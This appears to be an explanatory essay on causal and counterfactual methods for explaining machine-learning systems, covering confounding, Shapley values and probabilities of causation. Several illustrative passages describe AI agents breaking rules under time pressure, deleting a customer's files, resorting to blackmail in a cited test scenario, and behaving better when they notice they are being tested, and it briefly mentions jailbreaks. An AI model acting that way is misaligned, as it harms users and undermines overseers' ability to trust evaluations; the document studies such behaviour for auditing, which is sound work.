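# What-if analysis as an explanation of machine-learning systems, and its limits for large models

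## What a what-if explanation is

A what-if analysis explains a machine-learning system's behaviour by changing one thing, in the system or its input, and comparing how often an outcome occurs with and without the change. Reviewers use it because most of these systems have too many parts for anyone to follow the computation from input to output. The outcome under review is normally undesired, such as a bank's scoring model refusing a loan to somebody who would have repaid it, or a language model writing instructions for making a poison. The reasoning is older than machine learning and comes from efforts in statistics to find out whether a drug works and in philosophy to work out what makes something an explanation.

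### Three questions about a refused loan

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant with a low income. A reviewer who wants to know what income had to do with the refusal can ask several questions. Do refused applicants tend to have low incomes? Would refusals fall if somebody raised applicants' incomes? Would this applicant have got the loan with a higher income?

The reviewer can use the bank's records to check whether low incomes and refusals go together. Let X=1 stand for a low income, X=0 for a higher one, and "bad" for a refusal. The share of low earners who were refused gives P(bad | X=1), the probability of refusal given a low income, which the reviewer compares with P(bad | X=0). If refusals are more common among low earners than among higher earners, then low earners are also more common among the refused than among the approved. The association holds equally in both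 directions, which suggests that it does not yet establish a cause.

To learn whether refusals would fall, somebody has to change incomes, or at least the figure in the income field. The notation do(X=1) means setting X to 1 from outside, regardless of what normally determines it, and P(bad | do(X=1)) is the probability of refusal when X is set this way. Subtracting P(bad | do(X=0)) gives the average causal effect of a low income. If the model refuses 50 of 100 applications when all of them state a low income, and 30 of the same 100 when all of them state a higher one, the effect is 20 percentage points. The gap in refusal rates between low and higher incomes in the bank's records may be larger or smaller, because some other factor (a confounder) may influence both income and refusal.

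The question of whether this applicant would have got the loan is about one past case. The answer is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened in that case if one thing had been different.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics for such questions, sorts them into three levels in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2019). From lowest to highest, they are association, intervention and counterfactuals. For example, people who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, which is an association. An example of a question about an intervention is what would happen to sales if the shop doubled its price. Old sales figures won't answer it unless the market was in the same condition when the price was last that high. Pearl writes a counterfactual as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y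 had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. Someone who can answer questions at one level can also answer those below it, but not the reverse. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, 2021) proves that data from one level are almost always insufficient to answer questions at higher levels.

The step from intervention to counterfactual is less obvious, but the hundred applications illustrate it. With a higher income, refusals might drop from 50 to 30 because 20 of the refused applicants would get the loan and no other decision would change. They might also drop because all 50 would get it while, oddly, 30 of the people who had it would lose it. The average causal effect is 20 points either way, but the chance that income made the difference for a randomly chosen low earner who was refused is 40 percent in the first case and 100 percent in the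 second. A reviewer who has only the two totals can't tell which case is true. Medical trials have the same problem because, as Pearl notes, nobody can re-run the experiment on people who took a drug to see how they would have fared without it.

### Why a what-if answer counts as an explanation

Woodward (1997), a philosopher of science, argues that a good explanation shows both that the outcome was to be expected and how it would have changed under other conditions. It therefore answers a range of "what if things had been different" questions. For example, the law that gives the strength of the electric field around a long charged wire also gives the field if the wire is bent into a loop. The explanation leaves out the wire's colour because repainting the wire would not change the field.

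The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives a sharper version of the test, in which C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of E's values. An intervention here is an unconfounded manipulation that affects E only through C. Replacing the low earner's whole file with a high earner's would not be an intervention on income, since the new file might also contain a longer credit history. The test also rules out a man's explanation that he has not become pregnant because he takes birth control pills, since he would not be pregnant without them either.

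Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, carry this over to algorithms whose workings nobody can inspect. They hold that a feature helps explain an algorithm's output if, under suitable background conditions, some intervention on the feature changes the distribution of the output. This makes explanation run in one direction, as it should. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse, even though the two are correlated. The definition also rules out a common kind of "importance" score, which can be high for a feature that merely accompanies what the algorithm is tracking. A high score of that sort neither supports generalisation nor guides action.

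Sani and colleagues also think that the candidate causes (the things a reviewer could change and suspects may matter) should be ones a person can recognise, such as fluid in the lung on a chest X-ray. A single pixel contributes almost nothing by itself. But the algorithm computes from pixels, so an explanation in terms of fluid is only an approximation, which they describe as intentionally coarse.

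### Explaining a rate and explaining one decision

The aim of that work is to explain what changes the rate at which the algorithm returns "pneumonia". The average causal effect also describes a rate, so it suits an auditor checking a bank's lending as a whole. The refused applicant wants her own case explained, and the hundred applications show how poorly the average can do that. Inferring the rate from one case is no safer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) considers a language model that complied with one harmful prompt. Showing that some change to the model's internal activity would have made it decline supports a claim about that run, but not about any other input without further assumptions.

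Explaining a single event also requires a contrast. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of someone asking why American growth is 2 percent. The answer depends on whether the comparison is with an expected 5 percent or with shrinking economies elsewhere. In the loan case, "why did the model refuse her?" may mean "why didn't it accept her?" or "why did it refuse her when it accepted her neighbour, who earns the same?" Her income can explain the refusal in the first case but not in the second. Even a comparison with "a higher income" needs a figure, because the model might still refuse her at 30,000 a year but accept her at 60,000.

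The reviewer also has to decide what else changes when income does. She can edit the income on the form and leave the rest, or she can imagine an applicant who had earned more for years and so had more savings and less debt. Editing the form tests only how the model responds to income, while the second approach also depends on how income affects savings and debt in the world the applications come from. *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) argues that questions about the model and the world must be kept separate. Explaining why most successful applicants are male requires a causal model of the world, while explaining how the system weighs its features requires a causal model of the system. Methods that search for the smallest input change that would reverse a decision have often blurred this distinction because they treat the features as independent of one another, as Sani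 and colleagues point out. The edited form may be enough for a regulator checking whether the model uses income, but an applicant wondering whether to look for a better-paid job also needs to know what else would change with her income.

### What a reviewer can change

A field on a form is one possible cause of a model's output. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020) surveys methods that also vary parts of the model, its training settings and the examples it learned from.

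Input features are the easiest to change. In *Understanding LLM behavior in regulated financial tasks*, Bowen, Price and colleagues gave mortgage applications to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo and varied the stated race and credit score. Across 6,000 observations, stating that the applicant was Black lowered approvals by 8.5 percentage points compared with otherwise identical white applicants. Because each comparison used the same loan and changed only the stated race, this is an average causal effect of stated race. By comparison, a credit score one standard deviation higher raised approvals by 4.3 points in most of their estimates.

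With a language model, the wording of the instructions is another possible cause of the output. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, an earlier version of the mortgage work, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) tried simply instructing the model to make unbiased decisions. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) find the disparities in several generations of models and report that simple changes to the prompt can reduce them.

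A reviewer with access to the network's internals can also switch off a neuron, or overwrite an activation with its value from another run (activation patching).

Training data are the costly case. The direct method is to delete an example, retrain the model and see whether the prediction moves, which for a large model is hopeless to repeat example by example. Influence functions, which machine-learning researchers took over from robust statistics, estimate the result without retraining. For a model with parameters θ trained on n examples, the estimated difference that example z makes to a prediction ŷ is

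ŷ(θ) − ŷ(θ without z) ≈ −(1/n) ∇ŷᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is how the error on z responds to small changes in the parameters, H is the curvature of the training error, and ∇ŷ is how the prediction responds to small changes in the parameters. The product H⁻¹∇L(z) approximates, up to the factor 1/n, how far the parameters would shift if z were removed from the training data, and ∇ŷ converts that shift into a change in the prediction. Moraffah and colleagues report that when researchers removed large groups of examples, the estimates correlated with the actual effects but did not necessarily match them.

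A reviewer who changes the form leaves the trained model as it is and learns whether income affected the refusal. If she changes the training data instead, she can learn how the model came to weigh income as it does.

### What the answer is for

Most reviewers want the number so that they can fix the system, predict how it will behave elsewhere, or determine who or what was responsible for a harm.

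Fixing a model requires evidence from an intervention, which Joshi and colleagues illustrate with refusals of harmful requests. If activity in some layer of a network predicts whether the model will refuse, a reviewer can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not what would happen if she altered the activity. If she sets the activity herself and the refusal rate changes, she has found something she can adjust to change refusals under the conditions she tested. She can't conclude that the adjustment will hold up against new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

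Whether a causal relation predicts what happens in other settings depends on how widely it holds. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry gives the example of a spring, which pulls back in proportion to its extension until it is stretched too far and breaks. Effects in language models also hold only within limits. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues altered job applications to imply a candidate's race and gender, and the models' ratings slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. The tasks and measures differ, so this doesn't contradict the mortgage result, but a reviewer who had applied the mortgage result to hiring would have got the direction wrong. Gaebler and colleagues say the cause of the disparities they measured is unclear, but they suspect the later stages of training, in which developers try to correct bias.

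To judge responsibility, the reviewer needs the counterfactual. Pearl writes that in a civil court, a defendant is responsible for an injury if, but for the defendant's action, the injury would more likely than not have been avoided. In the example of the hundred applications, if nothing more is known about a refused applicant, income meets this standard when it made the difference for all of the refused but not when it made the difference for only 40 percent of them, even though the average causal effect is 20 points in both cases.

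Researchers blur these levels too. In a pilot study of 50 papers on model internals, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims with the evidence behind them and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They inferred a claim's strength largely from verbs such as "encodes", which researchers may use out of habit, so the figure is about wording and doesn't show that half the findings are wrong.

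### Running the system again

A reviewer can run a model again with one thing changed, which she cannot do with a patient or an economy. She submits the same application with a different income and everything else as before. If the model is deterministic, meaning the same input always yields the same output, the second run shows what the model would have done with that form. She can see which applicants' decisions change, and so tell apart the two cases that the totals could not separate.

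Language models usually choose each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness is involved. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, treats it as agreed that at temperature zero, re-running the model with the changed prompt gives the counterfactual output. Above zero, the method is disputed. Suppose someone asks a model for its favourite colour, gets "Blue", and wants to know what it would have said if asked about food instead. Beckers would ask it about food now, on the grounds that the earlier reply carries no information about the other one. The counterfactual probability of an answer is then its ordinary probability given the food prompt. Chatzi and colleagues, and Ravfogel and colleagues, treat the random draw as part of the original circumstances and carry it over into the imagined run, which biases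 the imagined output towards the actual one.

The main question is whether the random draw counts as part of "this same case". Beckers thinks the bias is useful for some purposes, but it hinders a reviewer who is looking for small changes to the prompt that make a large difference to the output. Reusing the draw also requires access to the sampling procedure, which the makers of the most popular commercial models don't give. A reviewer outside the company can only re-run the model many times and estimate the probability that the outcome would have differed.

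Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactuals about the inside of a network unverifiable without controlled supervision. This conflicts with Beckers less than it seems to. When someone edits an income field, it is clear what changed and what stayed fixed. But the condition "had the model not recognised the request as harmful" does not correspond to a particular set of internal values, so there is no definite computation to re-run until someone specifies them.

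Even when the change is definite, re-running the system doesn't guarantee understanding. In *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2016) used the methods of neuroscience to study a simulated chip that engineers understand at every level. In one experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would still load (Science News, *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*). Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference. Disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling some of the others stopped only one game.

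According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Jonas and Kording raise the idea that a transistor is a "Donkey Kong transistor" if disabling it stops only that game. They then dismiss the causal relationship as highly superficial, since the chip's designers set no transistor aside for a particular game. Each of the transistor results correctly answers a what-if question, but about a part too small to have a job that a person would recognise, and the chip has thousands of such parts. A large language model has billions, and Karimi doubts that tracking them one by one could ever add up to human comprehension. He proposes grouping them into a smaller number of causal variables that people can name, much as a radiologist talks about fluid in a lung and not about pixels.

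## When a difference in probabilities is an effect

Suppose a company has logs of 1,000 tasks it gave an AI agent, and a reviewer wants to know whether the instruction "finish quickly" makes the agent break its rules. Staff added the instruction to 400 of the 500 hard tasks but only 100 of the 500 easy ones. The agent broke a rule in 20 percent of the hard tasks and 2 percent of the easy tasks, both with and without the instruction.

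| Tasks | With "finish quickly" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 80 violations in 400 (20%) | 20 in 100 (20%) |
| Easy | 2 violations in 100 (2%) | 8 in 400 (2%) |
| All | 82 violations in 500 (16.4%) | 28 in 500 (5.6%) |

The instruction has no effect on the violation rate, but a reviewer who sees only the bottom row, with its gap of 10.8 percentage points, may conclude that the instruction almost triples the rate. Tasks with the instruction have more violations because most of them are hard. Difficulty is a confounder because it influences both whether staff add the instruction and whether the agent breaks a rule. If the company deleted the instruction from every task, it could expect the same 110 violations.

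### Adjusting for difficulty, or flipping a coin

If the logs record difficulty, the reviewer can compare tasks of equal difficulty and then average the results, giving each level its share of all the tasks. With D for difficulty, the formula is

P(bad | do(X=x)) = Σ_d P(bad | X=x, D=d) · P(D=d)

Half the tasks are hard, so the rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11% both with and without the instruction. The raw comparison shows a difference only because hard tasks make up 80% of one group and 20% of the other.

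The other remedy is to assign the instruction at random. If the company flips a coin for each of the 1,000 tasks, each group will have about 250 hard and 250 easy tasks, and about 55 violations. The reviewer doesn't need to know which tasks are hard, or even that difficulty matters. With about 500 tasks in each group, though, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 3 percentage points.

The logs resemble an example in *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, in which 13 of 20 members of Zeus's family receive a heart transplant. Seven of the 13 die, compared with three of the seven who don't receive one. But sicker relatives are more likely to get a transplant, and after adjusting for this, the risk of death is 50 percent either way. As with the hundred loan applications, the average doesn't show what happens to individuals. A transplant would kill six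 relatives who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die. Similarly, "finish quickly" might cause violations in some tasks while preventing as many in others.

Adjustment also depends on how accurately the confounder is measured. Suppose one in ten tasks, at random, had the wrong difficulty label. Among tasks labelled "hard", the violation rate would then be 19.5 percent with the instruction and 14.5 percent without it. Among those labelled "easy", it would be 7.5 percent with the instruction and 2.5 percent without it. After adjusting for difficulty, the reviewer would still find an effect of about 5 percentage points, nearly half the original gap.

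### What has to hold

*Chapter 3* of a set of UC Davis course notes lists three conditions for estimating effects from data in which nobody assigned the treatment: exchangeability, positivity and consistency.

Exchangeability means that the two groups would have had the same violation rate if both had received the instruction, and also if neither had. In the logs, this fails for the groups as a whole but holds among tasks of equal difficulty, which is why the adjustment works.

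Positivity, which the University of Oxford's *Chapter 9 Causal assumptions* also calls overlap, requires every kind of task to have some chance of arriving with the instruction and some chance of arriving without it. If staff had added the instruction to every hard task, the logs would contain no hard tasks without it for comparison.

Consistency means that if a task had the instruction, its recorded outcome is the one that setting the instruction would have produced. This requires the instruction to have only one version, or all its versions to have the same result. Hernán and Robins explain that the effect of a heart transplant is not well defined if the patient, Zeus, would survive with one surgeon and die with another. They also assume that one individual's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. An agent that keeps notes from task to task could violate this assumption, because rushing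 one task might change how it does the next.

A reviewer who sets the input herself gets exchangeability and positivity by design, since she can run every task with and without the instruction. Running the same task both ways resembles a crossover experiment in medicine, in which one patient receives both treatments in turn. According to Hernán and Robins, this comparison gives the effect on that patient only if the earlier treatment doesn't affect the later outcome and neither the treatment effect nor the untreated outcome changes over time. The reviewer can meet the first requirement by starting the agent afresh for each run, but a provider that updates the model between runs would violate the second.

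Consistency is harder to ensure, because a reviewer can't change a fact in a prompt without changing some words. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 percent of them. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed its answer in 14.1 percent. The swap did affect the output, but the similar rates give little reason to think that gender was responsible rather than the effect of any small edit. They propose comparing each edit of this kind with paraphrases that change a similar share of the text. When they applied this method to an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests were significant.

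However, a count of changed answers ignores their direction. If every gender swap that changed an answer led to worse care for women, that would matter even if paraphrases changed just as many answers at random. Yang and colleagues also use a regression that tests for direction. Their approach did detect gender bias in a task of guessing people's occupations from their biographies.

Setting the input can also fail to isolate the intended effect when a language model simulates a human subject. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) considers studies in which researchers describe a user in a prompt and have the model simulate that user's response to one of two products. In the training data, people who chose the first product may have differed from those who chose the second, so naming the product can change what kind of person the model portrays. The researchers have measured the prompt's effect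 on the model's output, but they can't treat it as the product's effect on a given kind of user. One remedy is to elicit more of the user's attributes and adjust for them.

With logs alone, a reviewer can check positivity for the recorded factors, but she can't check exchangeability, because that would require outcomes that never occurred. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) analyses records from programs that automatically rewrite prompts to improve a model's score. The analysis adjusts for the prompt's length, the dataset and several other factors, but not for the prompt's past failures, which weren't measured. The programs tend to add general instructions after a prompt has failed, so a general instruction may look harmful because it was added to a prompt that was already doing badly. The programs also often change several things at once. For these reasons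 the paper reports only an association, which seems right, and the same caution applies to most logs of agents at work.

The supposed cause may also be something the model wrote, such as "I need to hurry" in its reasoning before it breaks a rule. Because no experimenter chose which runs would contain that sentence, whatever led the model to write it may also have led it to break the rule. The same problem arises when models behave better in runs where they remark that they are being tested. Adjusting for a shared cause inside the network would require measuring it.

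The reviewer can instead insert the sentence into the reasoning and let the model continue. This makes the runs with and without the sentence comparable, but an inserted sentence may not affect the model in the same way as one it would have written itself. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports such insertions in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. In one run, the inserted sentence expressed doubt about the plan, and the model carried on with the plan without addressing the doubt. That is evidence about the inserted sentence at that point in the reasoning. Doubt that the model had reached on its own might still have changed its plan.

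### What happens to the other inputs

As with the income on the loan form, a reviewer who changes one input must decide how to set the others. She can keep their recorded values, draw new values without regard to the change, or adjust them to reflect how the change would affect them in the world.

The choice can reverse the answer. *Causal Dependence Plots*, by Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, shows this with invented data on parents' income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S. Apart from random noise, F = 2P³ and S = F − P². Suppose a model has learned the salary formula exactly, and a reviewer raises P from 0.5 to 1 (in arbitrary units). If she lets funding respond, it rises from 0.25 to 2, and the predicted salary rises from 0 to 1. If she holds funding at 0.25, the predicted salary falls from 0 to −0.75.

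The rise of 1 is the total effect of income on the prediction, and the fall of 0.75 is the direct effect. The indirect effect is what happens if income stays at 0.5 while funding moves to the value that the higher income would have given it, which raises the prediction by 1.75. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, define the three for a network with output Ŷ. Let X go from x₀ to x, let Z be the inputs that X influences, and let Z(x) be the values they take when X is x. Then

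total = E[Ŷ | do(X=x)] − E[Ŷ | do(X=x₀)]

direct = E[Ŷ | do(X=x, Z=Z(x₀))] − E[Ŷ | do(X=x₀, Z=Z(x₀))]

indirect = E[Ŷ | do(X=x₀, Z=Z(x))] − E[Ŷ | do(X=x₀, Z=Z(x₀))]

where E stands for the average. Reddy and colleagues describe the total as the sum of the other two, and in the salary example it is. This fails when the effect of X depends on Z. If a model multiplies X by Z, and Z always copies X, then raising X from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 1, while the direct and indirect effects are both zero.

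An ordinary neural network has no connections from one input to another, so changing a single input can reveal only its direct effect. Reddy and colleagues add connections that follow the known causal relations between the inputs and train them along with the rest of the network. In their fairness example, a model predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role, and they hold that status should affect the prediction only through education and job role. Separating direct from indirect effects lets an auditor check this, but whether the indirect effect is acceptable is a moral or legal question.

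Standard charts also show direct effects. A partial dependence plot varies one input, holds the others at their recorded values in each case, and averages the predictions. Loftus and colleagues prove that this average is the natural direct effect on the prediction. Their causal dependence plots can show the total effect, but a reviewer must know how the inputs influence one another and supply a causal model of them. For each case and each value of the chosen input, the reviewer uses the model to simulate what the other inputs would have been, feeds all the inputs to the predictor, and plots the average prediction. In real measurements of proteins in human cells, the total effect curve for one protein rose while its direct effect curve fell. A wrong causal model can give a misleading plot, so when several models are plausible, Loftus and colleagues draw the range of curves they produce.

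In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) measure the effect of setting input xᵢ to a value α as the average output under do(xᵢ=α) minus a baseline, which is that same quantity averaged over all the values xᵢ could take. In principle, they would sample the other inputs from the data regardless of α, but in practice they approximate the result from means and covariances to save computation. Over the whole dataset, sampling the other inputs together gives the same average as keeping each case's other inputs at their recorded values, because both methods give every recorded combination equal weight.

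Their method therefore captures the total effect only if the inputs don't cause one another. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume this, though they allow the inputs to share a hidden common cause. The assumption is reasonable for images, since changing one pixel doesn't alter its neighbours. They acknowledge that it fails when a network's output at one step becomes its input at the next, which is how a language model writes a reply.

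Chattopadhyay and colleagues average over the other inputs because they think older methods let those inputs distort the result. One example is a function that multiplies a by b, with both starting at 2. A popular method called integrated gradients credits a with about 3.5 when the inputs are 3 and 5, but with about 51 when they are 3 and 100, although a is 3 both times. They call this misleading, and they have a point if the goal is an overall picture of the model. But someone explaining a single decision would want to know that raising a from 2 to 3 adds 100 to the output when b is 100 and only 5 when b is 5.

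### The dispute over Shapley values

Many explanation tools report Shapley values, an idea from game theory that divides the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. The calculation starts with no inputs known, adds them one at a time, and records how far each one moves the expected prediction. Since the order matters, it averages over all orders. With n inputs, the share of input i is

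φᵢ = Σ_T [v(T with i) − v(T)] / (n · C(n−1, |T|))

where T runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, v(T) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in T are known, and C(n−1, |T|) is the number of such sets with as many members as T.

The dispute is about how to calculate v(T), because a model needs a value for every input, including the unknown ones. The conditional version draws values for the unknown inputs from cases that share the known values, while the interventional version draws them from all cases.

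Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional version using a model whose output equals its first input. In the data, the two inputs always match, and both are 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. When both are 1, the prediction is 1, which is 0.5 above the average, and this 0.5 is divided between the inputs. Under the conditional version, learning that the second input is 1 reveals that the first is too, so each gets 0.25. Under the interventional version, setting the second input to 1 reveals nothing about the first, so the first gets the whole 0.5. An auditor who used the conditional version would report that the model relies on the second input, which it does not use.

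The designers of SHAP, a widely used software package, defined its values conditionally but approximated them with the interventional calculation because the conditional values are hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was the right quantity, and they warn against attempts to "improve" it. Their argument does not depend on a causal model of the world, because the numbers in the input fields cause the output regardless of what links income to savings outside the computer.

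Some researchers nevertheless want to credit an input that has no effect of its own. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) traces the disagreement to whether indirect influence should count. A lender's model may not use an applicant's race but may use a postcode that reflects it, and an auditor could reasonably want the explanation to credit race. Each version also has a practical drawback. The conditional one requires a further model of how the inputs are related. The interventional one runs the system on combinations of inputs unlike anything in its training data, where a real model's behaviour may be arbitrary. Even the two-input example requires evaluating the model on mismatched inputs, which never occur.

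The conditional version is still a poor measure of indirect influence, because it gives inputs credit for correlation regardless of which one is the cause. In an example from *Counterfactual explainability of black-box prediction models* (Gao and Zhao, 2024), one video channel copies another's videos, and a model predicts the revenue. Although the two inputs are identical in the data, Gao and Zhao would give all the credit to the original rather than split it equally. They would do so even if the model read only the copy, whereas Janzing and colleagues would then give all the credit to the copy. These answers don't conflict, because Gao and Zhao's is about what produced the input and Janzing and colleagues' is about which input the model used. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) includes what produced the inputs in its calculation by setting some inputs through interventions and letting the others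 respond, so an input that contributes neither directly nor indirectly gets zero.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) endorses the advice that anyone who publishes Shapley values should state which version they computed. In the loan example, the interventional version suits the regulator and the causal version suits the applicant. The conditional version measures association, showing which inputs would help somebody guess the prediction.

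### Effects on the output and effects in the world

An input can affect a model's output without affecting the outcome the model predicts. Suppose someone trains a model on the agent's logs to forecast violations, with the presence of "finish quickly" as its only input. Switching that input on raises the forecast from 5.6 to 16.4 percent, even though the instruction has no effect on the agent. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales.

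Under four conditions, an input is a direct cause of the real outcome exactly when it has a non-zero average effect on the prediction with the other inputs fixed. The model must reproduce the probabilities in the data exactly, and the statistical independences in the data must match those that the causal structure implies. The data must include every relevant variable, and no input may be a consequence of the outcome. Adding difficulty as an input to the forecasting model would meet these conditions, provided nothing else matters, and the forecast would no longer change with the instruction. An input that affects the outcome only through other inputs would also show no effect.

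When a direct cause is missing from the data, an input that influences it or results from it can stand in for it and show an effect. For example, if hot weather is the missing cause of drownings, ice cream sales can stand in for it. Cheng and colleagues accept stand-ins in explanations, which makes sense if the aim is to judge whether a model has picked up a sensible signal. However, closing ice cream stalls would not prevent drownings. Some inputs that are neither causes nor stand-ins can also show an effect, and independence tests can remove only some of them. If a missing cause has no stand-in, Cheng and colleagues consider a causal reading impossible.

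No real model fits its data exactly, and a model can get the direction of an effect wrong. In the salary example, one of the models that Loftus and colleagues trained predicted higher salaries for higher parental income with funding held fixed, although the true formula gives lower salaries. This problem doesn't arise when a reviewer tests the agent itself, because the agent's output is the behaviour under review.

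### Measures of strength

There are several ways to express the size of an effect. Suppose a randomised test shows that a faulty tool raises the violation rate on easy tasks from 2 to 6 percent. The risk difference is 4 percentage points, or one extra violation in every 25 tasks. The risk ratio is 3. The attributable fraction is the extra violations as a share of all violations in tasks with the faulty tool, which is (6 − 2)/6, or 67 percent.

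Now suppose that contradictory instructions raise the violation rate on hard tasks from 20 to 30 percent and are present in 80 percent of those tasks, while the faulty tool is present in 10 percent of easy tasks. The last column of the table gives the attributable fraction for all tasks of each difficulty, including those without the cause.

| Cause | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Attributable fraction, tasks with the cause | Attributable fraction, all tasks of that difficulty |
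|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty tool (easy tasks) | 4 points | 3 | 67% | 17% |
| Contradictory instructions (hard tasks) | 10 points | 1.5 | 33% | 29% |

The faulty tool ranks first by the ratio and by the attributable fraction in tasks with the cause. These two measures always give the same ranking, since the fraction is 1 − 1/ratio. Contradictory instructions rank first by the other two measures. The ranking by ratio also depends on whether the reviewer counts tasks with a violation or tasks without one. If the reviewer counts tasks without a violation, contradictory instructions have the larger effect by ratio, because they multiply the share of such tasks by 0.875 (from 80 to 70 percent), while the faulty tool multiplies it by 0.96 (from 98 to 94 percent).

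The difference is the most useful measure for deciding what to fix first, when combined with how common the cause is. With 500 tasks of each kind, repairing the tool would prevent about 2 violations and removing the contradictions about 40. Hernán and Robins note that the difference, unlike the ratio, is also the average of the effects on individual cases. In their example, a treatment that raises a risk from 1 to 3 in a million also has a ratio of 3, but it adds only two cases per million people. The faulty tool's ratio of 3 would be more worrying if the tool also tripled violations on hard tasks, but a test on easy tasks can't show whether it does.

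An attributable fraction of 67 percent can differ from the chance that the faulty tool was needed for a particular violation. That chance, the probability of necessity, can be higher than the attributable fraction, as it was in the second version of the hundred loan applications.

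## Which cause produced one particular outcome

A company picks half of its agent's tasks at random and adds a warning that the budget is almost spent. The agent breaks a rule in 30 percent of the tasks with the warning and 10 percent of those without it, so the warning's average effect is an increase of 20 percentage points. In one task with the warning, the agent breaks a rule by deleting a customer's files. The customer asks whether the agent would have deleted them without the warning.

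The average can't show whether the warning caused a particular violation, just as it couldn't explain a particular outcome among the hundred loan applications. Let c be the number of tasks in every 100 where the agent would break a rule only without the warning. Without the warning, 10 tasks in 100 end in a violation, so 10 − c would end in one either way. With the warning, 30 tasks end in a violation, so 20 + c of those violations depend on it. The experiment doesn't reveal c, which could be anything from 0 to 10, so the chance that the warning made the difference to a given one of these 30 violations is between two thirds and 1.

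### Necessity and sufficiency

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines three quantities for questions like the customer's. Let Y₁ be the outcome a task would have with the warning and Y₀ the outcome without it, where 1 means a violation and 0 means none. X records whether the task actually had the warning, and Y records its actual outcome.

Probability of necessity: PN = P(Y₀=0 | X=1, Y=1)

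Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Y₁=1 | X=0, Y=0)

Probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P(Y₁=1 and Y₀=0)

The customer is asking about PN. PS is the chance that the warning would have led to a violation in a task that had neither. It matters to a company thinking of adding the warning to tasks that have gone well so far. PNS is the share of all tasks that would have a violation with the warning and none without it.

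Write p₁ for P(bad | do(X=1)) and p₀ for P(bad | do(X=0)). If the company assigns X at random, then

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

Dividing all three parts by p₁ gives the bounds on PN, and dividing them by 1 − p₀ gives the bounds on PS. For the warning, PNS lies between 0.2 and 0.3, PN between 0.67 and 1, and PS between 0.22 and 0.33. Tian and Pearl find such bounds by treating the shares of tasks that respond in each possible way as unknowns and searching for the highest and lowest values that fit the data. Narrowing the range requires further data or assumptions. The two versions of the hundred loan applications were at opposite ends of their own range.

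When the cause raises the risk, the lower bound on PN is the attributable fraction, 1 − 1/(risk ratio). Courts have often held a defendant responsible if the risk ratio exceeds 2, since PN must then exceed one half. Tian and Pearl call this practice conservative. The contradictory instructions raised violations from 20 to 30 percent, a risk ratio of only 1.5, but their PN could be anywhere from 33 to 100 percent.

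### Narrowing the range

If the warning never prevents a violation, c is 0 and each range shrinks to its lowest value, so PN is two thirds, PNS is 0.2 and PS is 0.22. This assumption, called monotonicity, is often reasonable in medicine, where a toxin is unlikely to protect anybody from the disease it causes. It is riskier for an agent, because a budget warning might make it cut corners on some tasks and stop before doing harm on others. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) gives ways to estimate PN and PS under either monotonicity or an independence assumption, but notes that both assumptions may fail in practice.

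Data can sometimes refute monotonicity. If monotonicity holds, the violation rate in ordinary logs can't be higher than the rate with the warning on every task, or lower than the rate with the warning on none. A violation rate of 35 percent in the logs would mean that the warning sometimes prevents violations, or that the logged tasks differed from those in the experiment.

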